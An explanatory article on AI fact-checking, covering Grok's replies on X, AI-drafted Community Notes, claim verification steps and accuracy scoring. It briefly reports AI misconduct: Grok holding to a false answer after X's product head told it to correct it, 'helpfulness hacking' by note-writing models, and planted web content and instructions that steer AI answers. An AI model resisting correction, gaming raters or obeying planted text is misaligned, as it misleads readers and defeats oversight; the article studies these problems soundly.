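# AI systems as fact-checkers and arbiters of disputed claims

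## AI systems that check facts and settle disputes

Fact-checking means comparing a public claim with the evidence and publishing a verdict of true, false, mixed or impossible to verify. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes used to do most of this work, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. On X (formerly Twitter), people ask the chatbot Grok whether posts are true, and automated accounts draft many of the correcting notes that appear under posts. Some proposals would also let AI systems make binding decisions in disputes.

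On October 18, 2025, crowds gathered across the United States for the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. At about 11:35 a.m., the news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a packed Boston Common, and clips of it spread on X. A user who doubted the footage had two quick ways to get it checked. They could reply to the post, tag Grok and ask whether it was true. Grok answers such questions in public, typically within seconds (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). They could also request a Community Note, a short sourced note that appears under a post if enough volunteer raters approve of it.

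An AI system with the account name Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note for the Boston clip, according to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025). The draft gave three links and wrongly dated the video to a 2017 protest in Boston. In *Fact Check* (Lead Stories, 2025), Thompson compared landmarks in the pictures and found that the 2017 crowd had stood in a different part of the Common. Another station had also broadcast the 2025 crowd live, twenty minutes before MSNBC did.

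Raters never approved the draft note, and a screenshot of it carries the label "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". But people who could see the draft shared the screenshot, and Grok repeated the false date to users who asked about the video. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, concluded that Grok's answer seemed to come from the unapproved note, whose links did not support its claim (quoted in The Alaska Current, 2025). On 19 October Senator Ted Cruz asked on X why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". PolitiFact found similar footage from the same day on four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire, and rated Cruz's statement False. The post later disappeared from his account.

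Grok and the note-writing account made the same mistake in different roles. Grok was giving advice to one person, who had asked for it and could ignore it. Other users can read the exchange, but Wack and Warren cite research by Bobek and colleagues in which Grok's answers often reached only small audiences. Advice is easy to give, though, and Grok gives a lot of it. Among the posts that Wack and Warren sampled from early 2026, Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with a visible Community Note. The sample holds only posts that somebody had asked Grok about, so the ratio overstates how common Grok's answers are relative to notes, but the gap is wide.

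The note-writing account was proposing a public correction. If a note wins approval, it appears under the post for every reader, and users then repost and like the post less. A note carries no penalty. X says on its help page that notes do not represent the company's viewpoint, that a note alone will not get a post removed, and that the post's author can ask for another review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a similar programme and promises on its *Community Notes* page that a note will not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it.

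A ruling takes effect whether or not the losing side accepts it. One example is an arbitrator's award in a contract dispute. Another is Meta's removal of misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta uses both machine learning and human reviewers to enforce its rules. Nobody ruled on the Boston clip, but if an AI system with the power to remove it had got the date wrong, it would have taken a true report off the site, and MSNBC would have needed a way to appeal.

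### How Community Notes works

Any X user who meets the entry requirements can become a contributor. A contributor who writes a note marks the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and links to sources. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A public algorithm uses these ratings to determine whether the note is shown. It is called a bridging algorithm because it favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. A note with many helpful ratings from only one political camp can therefore stay hidden.

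Each note has one of three statuses. "Currently Rated Helpful" means that people who usually disagree have found the note helpful, and only notes with this status appear under the post for everyone to see. "Currently Rated Not Helpful" means that raters have agreed the note is not helpful. All other notes are marked "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see them. The effective minimum is about ten ratings for a note to be shown and five for it to be judged not helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), an account by X's own team.

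The name "Needs More Ratings" is a little misleading because it covers two situations. Some notes have few ratings, with 54% of those in this status having fewer than ten. Others have many ratings, but raters with differing viewpoints haven't agreed. A reader who sees a screenshot of such a note cannot tell which happened, and neither amounts to an endorsement. Most notes stay in this state. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, examined notes from September 2025 onward for CJR and found that well over three-quarters had no rating outcome yet.

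A note can also lose its helpful status. The Tow Center, again in CJR, followed a note that refuted a post about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it had fallen back to "Needs More Ratings". The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but the researchers found at least twenty other similar appeals from that channel and one other.

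Contributors to the programme may write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X does not display them. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok about. In the Boston case, people doubted a genuine video. A contributor who knew it was real could have corrected the senator's post, but could not have added a visible note under the clip itself saying it was genuine.

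On Community Notes, AI systems may write notes but may not rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of the Community Notes team, argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They hold that people's trust in a note depends much more on who evaluated it than on who drafted it. The Boston case partly supports their view. The human raters kept a false note off the post, but they had no control over screenshots of the draft or over what Grok read.

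An automated account has to qualify before raters see its notes. According to Miller and colleagues, X examines the account's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A small language model then scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. None of these checks verifies that the linked page supports the note, so a draft like the Boston one, which was neutral in tone and had links on a related subject, could do well on all of them.

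Some developers add their own check that a cited page supports the note. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, describes a program in which one AI model searches the web and summarises what it finds, and a second drafts the note. The program then opens the linked page and tests whether its text supports the draft. The developer added this step because language models tend to invent web addresses. Further filters discard notes on jokes and notes that mostly agree with the post.

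### From Birdwatch to Collaborative Notes

Twitter launched Community Notes on 25 January 2021 as a pilot in the United States called Birdwatch. Keith Coleman, the vice president who announced it, hoped for a quick response to misleading posts with context "that people trust and find valuable", The Washington Times (2021) reported. At first, the notes did not appear on tweets. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and made Community Notes their main replacement.

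Meta followed in January 2025, announcing that it would stop paying outside organisations to check posts in the United States. PBS reported that Meta thought the experts had biases of their own and were checking too much. The American programme ended on Monday, 7 April 2025 (The Hill, *Meta fact-checking program to officially end Monday*). Professional fact-checkers still work for Meta in other countries, but the company is testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries with the aim of replacing the fact-checkers there too.

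Grok's public replies arrived between those two dates. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported that, as of 7 March 2025, users could tag Grok in a post and get an answer there. This may have drawn effort away from notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, described research in which the numbers of note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes and suggested that chatbots may replace notes more than they complement them, but said their data could not establish a cause. If chatbots do replace notes, the person who asks Grok gets an answer but later readers of the post see no note.

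X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. By June 2026, the Community Writer, an AI note writer that X's own team runs, was producing 52% of all shown notes.

Collaborative Notes, which X launched on 5 February 2026, combine AI and human writing. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reported that at first only contributors with "top writer" status could start one, and that Grok would write the drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. After a top writer flags a post, the system collects the post, its comments, any images or video and any existing notes, and the model writes a draft. Automatic filters reject drafts that look like spam or that score low on the model's own estimate of accuracy, and the system tries again up to ten times. Contributors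 then rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words.

The usual scoring begins once a draft has at least five ratings. If raters find the draft unhelpful, the system readily replaces it with a new version that may include their suggestions, but the bar for changing a draft they find helpful is much higher. The status locks after two weeks without changes. The model researches and writes the drafts, and volunteers edit and judge them. People still write notes from scratch, and in June 2026, 30% of the posts with a shown note had no AI proposal.

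### What the system should aim at

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it. For a fact-checking system, the problem begins before training, when somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Designers can choose from at least four standards: the truth, agreement among people with different views, the satisfaction of the person asking, and the wishes of the system's owner. These may all lead to the same answer on an easy claim, but they led to different answers about a video of a crowd in a park.

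Truth is the obvious choice, and it would have worked for the Boston clip, since landmarks and other stations' broadcasts settled the date. But to train or test a system for truth, a designer needs a set of claims with verdicts already known to be right, and for contested claims there is often no set that everyone accepts. Wack and Warren cite a test by Renault and colleagues, who had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. The professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Verdicts from Grok 3, the version then in use, agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. That is poor compared with a perfect score, but about as well as the professionals agreed with each other, and we can't tell from these figures alone which comparison is the right one.

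Judging notes by whether raters agree avoids the need for an answer key, which is much of its appeal to platforms. Meta says that it does not think it should be an arbiter of truth and that it wants to surface what people find helpful. X's team built the Community Writer to get as many notes as possible rated helpful. The risk is that notes rated helpful may not be accurate. Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model that learns from ratings becomes very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. The opposite failure is just as possible, since an accurate note that one camp dislikes will stay hidden.

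A system that aimed to satisfy whoever asked would have done even worse on the Boston clip. It would have told some people that MSNBC had faked its crowd and others that it had not, depending on what they wanted to hear.

A chatbot's owner can influence its answers by changing a few lines of its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and users normally do not see. In May 2025, some of Grok's answers denied the Holocaust, and the chatbot repeatedly brought up the false claim that white South Africans were the victims of a genocide. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then published the prompt, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts. If that explanation is right, one person with access to the prompt altered the answers many users received. An owner could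 deliberately make a subtler change that users would find much harder to notice.

Noticing an error may not be enough to fix it. In March 2026, after Israeli strikes on Tehran, a real video of fire running along the city's drainage canals went viral, and Grok told users that it showed a 2017 wildfire in California. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that users added notes to Grok's reply and posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, publicly told the chatbot to revise its answer in line with the Community Note. Grok replied that it had checked its sources again and still said the video was from California.

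## How a claim is checked and what a verdict says

The dispute over the Tehran video was about one fact, where somebody had filmed a fire. Political claims are often harder to check, because one sentence can combine several facts with a guess about causes or an opinion. In the first presidential debate of 2020, Donald Trump said that he had "brought back 700,000 jobs" in manufacturing and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact rated the statement False. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) opens with it as an example of the work that researchers hope to automate.

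In fact-checking, a claim is an assertion about the world that someone could verify with readily available evidence. "I woke up at 7 am today" does not qualify because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" does not because it expresses a taste. Evidence is information from outside the claim, such as text, tables or images, that helps determine whether the claim is right. The verdict is the checker's conclusion, and the justification explains how the evidence led to it.

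### From claim to verdict

An automated checker starts by picking claims worth checking. One common test, which Guo and colleagues take from earlier work, is whether the general public would want to know if the claim is true. "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" passes and "water is wet" fails. The result depends on who applies the test. The public may care less about a falsehood that harms a small minority, and a system that learns from past choices will learn that preference. Context also matters, as *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) points out. "Brought back nothing" can't be checked without knowing that Trump was talking about factory jobs.

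The system then looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim. This step is part of the standard sequence at CheckThat!, a research competition for fact-checking software, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). For the jobs statement, the search would find PolitiFact's article, and the system would adopt its verdict. If nobody had checked the claim, the system would have to check it on its own.

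In many recent designs a language model first breaks a complicated claim into smaller ones and then looks for evidence on each, a procedure that *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses to test such models. Trump's statement breaks up roughly like this:

| Part of the statement | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing gained 700,000 jobs under Trump | Count | Employment statistics, once the checker has chosen an end date |
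| Manufacturing gained no jobs under Obama and Biden | Count | Employment statistics, once the checker has chosen a start date |
| Trump brought the jobs back | Cause | An estimate of how many jobs would have returned under anybody |
| Trump did better for manufacturing (implied) | Comparison | Agreement on which years to compare and on what "better" means |

Sun, Wang and Xu (2026) argue in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* that splitting a claim brings in irrelevant evidence and so lowers accuracy. Their method instead gathers evidence on the people and things mentioned in the whole claim, then discards what is irrelevant. It beat competing methods on two standard datasets. Splitting the jobs statement could also cause a system to check both counts correctly but miss the comparison between them, which was the point of the statement.

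The system then searches for evidence, ranking documents by how relevant they seem to the claim and keeping the top few. The search is difficult when people phrase a claim very differently from the documents that could settle it, a problem that *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) finds especially in informal social media posts. A claim may also be too vague to search for. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built a program that lists what is missing from a post before it searches. One post accused Democrats of voting to have the government publish child abuse material, without naming any law. The program identified the law as the Epstein Files Transparency Act and found both the roll call and a clause that forbids releasing such material. When both methods used the same model and a single search, people preferred the program's notes to those from an undirected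 search in 59% of comparisons.

The system must then weigh what it has found. PolitiFact found that manufacturing had gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, well short of 700,000. It counted 916,000 under Obama and Biden, starting from the recovery after the Great Recession, and called this the fairest comparison if the pandemic losses under Trump were also ignored. Although the employment figures are facts, choosing the fairest comparison requires judgment. A critic could start the count when Obama took office, in the middle of the recession, and get a smaller gain. Job counts alone also cannot show who caused the gains. If Trump had then promised another million jobs, no evidence available in 2020 could have confirmed or refuted that figure. Whether a government should favour factory jobs over other jobs is a question of values.

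Many systems choose between three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems never assess whether the evidence is reliable. "Refuted" means that the retrieved documents contradict the claim, which shows that the claim is false only if those documents are right. On the jobs statement, such a system could refute the first count, refute the second for a stated starting date, and find too little evidence to decide the cause. PolitiFact's single "False" does not show these differences.

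The more ratings a scale has, the finer the distinctions fact-checkers must make. PolitiFact rates a statement "True" if it is accurate with nothing significant missing, and "Mostly True" if it is accurate but needs clarification. It rated Trump's claim that the murder rate in American cities had seen its biggest rise in 45 years Mostly True because he had left out the earlier decline. It rated Nancy Pelosi's claim that the House had never sued a sitting president True, although it noted that the claim understated past clashes between the two branches. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, use these two ratings to show how much depends on the word "significant".

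The last step is to justify the verdict. A bare list of sources is a weak justification because it does not show how the checker used them. Guo and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces readers, from a faithful one, which reports how the system reached its verdict. A model can easily produce a plausible explanation that is not faithful. In the 2026 CheckThat! task, systems received a professional's verdict along with the sources and had to write the fact-checking article. The DS@GT ARC team gave the verdict to a small language model so that it would write towards a known conclusion. That is a sensible way to write up a finished check, but it means that a fluent article full of citations may come from a model that never worked out the verdict.

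### Can anyone check a contested political claim?

Some scholars think fact-checkers, human or AI, attempt something impossible. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions before the events have happened. They attributed both habits to a belief that facts are never open to interpretation. A checker who believes this will assume that a politician who interprets the facts differently is lying.

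Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the two critics had drawn examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly, and had relied on anecdotes when they needed counts. She also presented a study that found fact-checkers highly consistent with each other. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 races, each examined by two or three of the main American fact-checkers. They agreed on between 95% and 100% of the claims.

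Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that fact-checkers might agree because they share a political bias. He is right that agreement alone cannot prove accuracy. But his objection is much weaker for claims about the number of factory jobs, which people of any party can look up, than for claims about what caused the gains.

The level of agreement also depends heavily on the claims. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (*"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes and, after some adjustment of the ratings, found one conflict among 749 matching claims. The three professionals in Renault's test, by contrast, often disagreed. Lee's team could compare only claims that both organisations had chosen to check, and those were probably clearer than the posts people bring to a chatbot. Different rating scales also make agreement harder to measure.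 An earlier study had found less agreement between PolitiFact and The Washington Post than Amazeen did, but editors at both told Poynter (2017) that the study had matched their scales too rigidly.

Nieminen and Sankari made the kind of count Amazeen had asked for, examining 846 PolitiFact ratings from 2007 to 2019. PolitiFact had given one rating to several claims in 279 cases (33%) and had rated something the researchers considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague remark, in 92 (11%). The first problem is easy to fix. If a politician calls an opponent an ex-convict and an immigrant, the checker can publish two ratings. The second is harder because people disagree about which claims are checkable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two researchers scored 0.92 on whether a check had combined claims but only 0.70 on whether a claim was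 checkable.

Uscinski and Butler identified real faults in fact-checking, but those faults are not grounds for rejecting it altogether, and the two sides are closer than they sound. *And That's a Fact* (2024), a review of the debate, notes that Uscinski accepts fact-checking for "verifiable statements" and that Amazeen thinks fact-checkers should deal only with those. The two sides still disagree about how much of politics such statements cover.

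In the review's example, the Danish fact-checking programme Detektor faulted police for using selected crime figures to claim progress on integration in Vollsmose, a housing area in Odense. Two months later it faulted a broadcaster for using interviews with eleven Somali women to claim that integration had failed. Both checks may well have been right, but a viewer who saw both still would not know whether integration was working. That depends on what counts as success, which cannot be determined from crime figures.

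Graves (2017), who worked alongside fact-checkers, takes a middle position in *Anatomy of a fact check*. He found that in unsettled cases they check whether the available evidence fits together rather than comparing the claim directly with reality. This is reasonable, and an automated system does the same with its search results, but it requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other. In *Fact-checking in journalism*, Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025) want checkers to say openly where they use their own judgment, which for the jobs statement would mean giving the start date next to the verdict. They also warn that AI systems may copy the biases of the people they learn from.

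### When "misleading" is the only verdict available

A platform's rules can also restrict which verdicts appear. As the Boston case showed, X will not display a Community Note confirming that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren measured how much this rule leaves out. They randomly sampled 10% of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used a phrase such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 queries. After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 questioned posts remained. A language model then sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

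Grok judged the posts people doubted to be true about as often as false. Among all the posts it answered about, it called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and it declined to judge the rest. Of the 19,042 posts that got a verdict of true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Community Notes gave the people asking little help. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, but only 3.3% had a note that was shown. The median shown note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

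X's scoring code lets a note reach helpful status only if its author marked the post as misleading, which rules out confirming notes. Confirming notes could earn a status until March 2022, when Twitter suspended this because raters often said the tweet did not need a note. X has since resumed rating them but still withholds helpful status, which its documentation says it plans to allow. Raters no longer seem to mind such notes. On the sampled posts, 60.6% of the ratings on confirming notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% on notes marking a post as misleading. These are raw ratings, so they do not show how many confirming notes would have passed the bridging algorithm.

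A reader who sees no note under a post cannot tell whether contributors checked it and found it accurate or never looked at it. Wack and Warren cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which labelling some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. This effect helps false posts that nobody has checked, and true posts that many people doubt still get no direct support.

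The rule also means that contributors who want to add context to an accurate post must call it "misleading" if they want anyone to see the note. Wack and Warren had a model classify 171 shown notes on posts that Grok had judged true. In 57.3% of cases, the note said that the central claim was false, so either Grok or the note was wrong. In 37.4%, the note did not dispute the central claim but criticized the framing, added a missing detail, or pointed out that facts had since changed. One note said that "the core story is true" and then corrected two lesser points. A developer who trained an AI note writer only on recent shown notes would give it many examples like this but none that simply confirmed a post.

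Across 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8% of the claims rated were judged true. Fact-checkers mostly choose which claims to check, and claims that look false are more obvious choices. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true. The gap suggests that the mix of verdicts depends heavily on who picks the claims.

The 51.4% figure is the share of posts that Grok judged true, which may differ from the share that are actually true because Grok makes mistakes. To test the figure, Wack and Warren checked 600 of the queried posts with Perplexity, a rival AI search service. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's verdicts of true and 79.8% of its verdicts of false. Correcting for the disagreements lowers the estimated share of true posts to 50.2%, which is still roughly half. But Uscinski's point about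 human fact-checkers also applies here, since two systems that read the same web pages can make the same mistake. Some of the questions were jokes or taunts, although dropping those raised the share of posts judged true only to 53.2%.

Users often had no way to check Grok's answers themselves. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support.

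### The reporting behind a machine's verdict

Much of the evidence an AI system finds exists only because a person collected it. *Redefining objectivity* (2025) examined 1,976 articles by fact-checkers in Britain, Germany, Portugal and Spain. The evidence in these articles consisted of documents, statements and the results of digital forensic tools. Professional checkers also ask the speaker for an explanation and consult experts. A system that only searches the web can't use the results of this work until someone publishes them.

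That dependence grew quickly during the war in Iran. Factnameh is a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, and its parent group, ASL19, counted Grok's mentions of it for *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*. Grok named Factnameh three times on 27 February 2026, the day before the American and Israeli attack began, then 147 times the next day and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in those weeks.

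Many of the replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed 160 children and five staff. Posts on X claimed the footage came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated its findings to people who asked. As in Boston, people doubted something real, but this time the chatbot had a good report to draw on. The count covers only replies that mention Factnameh, so it doesn't measure how often Grok was right about the war. ASL19 says Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material.

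The supply of such reports is not secure. Meta provided more than 45% of the fact-checking industry's revenue as of 2024, according to AEI, a Washington think tank critical of fact-checkers. It has since ended its American fact-checking programme. PolitiFact's Louis Jacobson told iMEdD Lab that his organisation had avoided large layoffs by moving staff to health claims, but that some others had not. Chatbots may add to the strain, since people who get a fact-checker's findings from Grok have less reason to visit the fact-checker's site.

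An AI system may be unable to read even a published report. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI services, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Some official sites also block bots. When the best source is missing, a system may use the nearest match instead, such as a report on a similar event years earlier. It should instead say that it has not found enough evidence and list where it looked. "No evidence" is a much stronger statement. AEI objected to a FactCheck.org headline that used those words about Trump's claim of rigged job numbers, arguing that no human or AI can search everything that exists. The objection is fair if readers take the phrase to mean that the claim is false.

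Planted sources are a worse problem, because they can make a wrong answer look well supported. Automated checking generally assumes that the evidence is factual, so the documents have to be trustworthy, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes. Someone can therefore try to change a verdict by changing what the model reads, without touching the model itself. ASL19 reports that people already plant content, and even instructions, to steer AI answers towards particular sources. A false story copied across several websites can look like independent confirmation, and a search that ranks pages by relevance may favour a page written to match the question. An automated checker has to find out who runs each site and where it got the story, as a careful editor would. Tests that use a curated set of documents won't show whether it can, because someone has already removed the bad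 ones.

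## What accuracy means and how it is measured

Besides relying on bad sources, an AI system can err by giving different answers to the same question. In June 2025, early in a war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The person who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged others to ask Grok. Users tagged Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 answers, which DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) compared. Until a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the answers said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. A few placed the wreckage in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself within a minute.

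Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the facts. DFRLab could measure it for this video because the video was certainly fake. Accuracy is much harder to measure for most claims, and people often report something else instead.

One substitute is consistency, which means giving the same verdict on the same claim every time. It is easy to measure because nobody needs to know whether the claim is true. Grok was inconsistent about the airport but not about another viral post, which said that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers about the general that DFRLab read, Grok consistently replied that it could not verify the claim. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports reliable answers to many of the questions and a handful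 of clear inconsistencies. But a system can also be consistently wrong, as Grok was when it kept answering that the Tehran fire was in California.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about ninety of every hundred verdicts it gives with 90% confidence will be right. A system with modest accuracy can still be well calibrated, and readers can use its answers safely because they can see from its stated confidence how likely each one is to be wrong.

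A verdict is faithful to its source if the cited page supports it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research at Washington University in St. Louis which found that about one in nine factual claims in the AI summaries above Google's search results had no support in the cited sources. A faithful verdict can still be wrong if its source is wrong. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had voiced concerns about the mayor's policies and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

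### Scoring against professionals who disagree

Researchers usually have no independent record of the facts, so they score a system against reference labels, which are normally the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. An agreement score is the share of claims on which the system gives the same verdict as the reference. It equals accuracy only if the reference is always right.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the largest study of AI fact-checking on X, scored Grok and Perplexity this way. It collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties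 were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, but this alone does not show bias.

The two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong. On the remaining third, the verdicts differed less sharply.

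Renault and colleagues then compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly less than the 64.0% of the time that the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface (API) agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, so the version that answered people on X was not the best one available.

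These figures come from the paper's February 2026 version. By September, the paper had two more authors, Lin and Pennycook, and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. The number of requests had also fallen to 1,555,275, perhaps partly because the researchers excluded about 5% of answers as humorous. Wack and Warren cite the September version for the figures given earlier, 57.9% for Grok 3 and 59.3% for the professionals on 188 posts.

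The gap between Grok and the professionals shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from the professionals, whose agreement with each other fell by 4.7 points, while Grok's score rose by 3.4. The earlier figures rest on only 100 posts, so a few unusual ones could move them by several points. The later figures deserve more weight because they rest on nearly twice as many posts, but they do not measure how often Grok or the professionals were right.

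For example, suppose two fact-checkers call a post false and a third calls it mixed. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so the professionals score 33%. A system that answers "false" matches two of the three people and scores 67%. It looks twice as good as the professionals, even though it only gave the same answer as the majority.

Disagreement among professionals also limits how high a perfect system could score. If each professional is right 77% of the time and no two ever make the same mistake, two of them will agree on about 59% of posts (0.77 × 0.77), close to the rate in the September version. A system that was always right would match a given professional only 77% of the time. On the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9% would mean it was right about 75% of the time. But if the professionals share some mistakes, perhaps because they read the same news reports, they are less accurate than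 their agreement suggests. A system that also reads those reports will get credit for repeating the mistakes.

Some posts may have no single right verdict, such as the jobs claim, where the dispute is over which years to count. When the professionals disagree on a post, it is better for researchers to publish each professional's verdict and report the system's score on disputed posts separately. Dropping all the disputed posts would leave only the easy ones.

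Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers named the model, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. But an earlier experiment by DeVerna and others found that inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging headlines.

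### Reproducing PolitiFact's ratings

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, in which 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek assessed more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact's archive. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it did not have enough information. PolitiFact's own rating counted as the correct answer.

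The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which is calculated from precision and recall. For each label, precision is the share of claims given that label that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving that label that received it. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

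Suppose a test has eight false claims and two true ones. System A labels every claim false. System B labels both true claims correctly but also labels two of the false ones true.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the reference | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| F1 for "false" | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "true" | 0 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Both systems match the reference equally often, but System A does not distinguish true claims from false ones, and macro F1 reveals this. Macro F1 suits PolitiFact's archive because favourable ratings are rare there. Wack and Warren cite one count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles rated a claim True or Mostly True.

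The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they relied only on what they had learned in training. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average, and one of Google's did slightly worse. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models, which almost never cited a page. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in 14 of its roughly 6,000 answers. OpenAI's search models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in about 45% of their answers, so part of their gain probably came from looking up the answer.

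The largest improvement came from curated evidence. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine that best matched the claim. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, and the average improvement across models was 233%. They concluded that the models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

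Every summary in the experiment ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when models received six or nine summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. A model could score very well by finding that summary and copying the rating, so the experiment does not establish that models can weigh evidence. It does show that they can reliably apply an existing fact-check, which is useful because many false claims are repeats of old ones. To test whether models can weigh evidence, researchers would have to give them the documents that PolitiFact's reporters consulted, without the article or its rating.

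Reproducing PolitiFact's six labels is also an odd goal. Macro F1 penalizes rating a False claim "Pants on Fire" as much as rating it True. PolitiFact uses "Pants on Fire" for claims that are ridiculous as well as false, a distinction that a reader deciding whether to share a post can ignore. In an earlier study by Hoes and colleagues, GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when they were merged into true and false. With all six labels, it correctly labelled only 10% of the True claims and 47% of the Mostly True ones.

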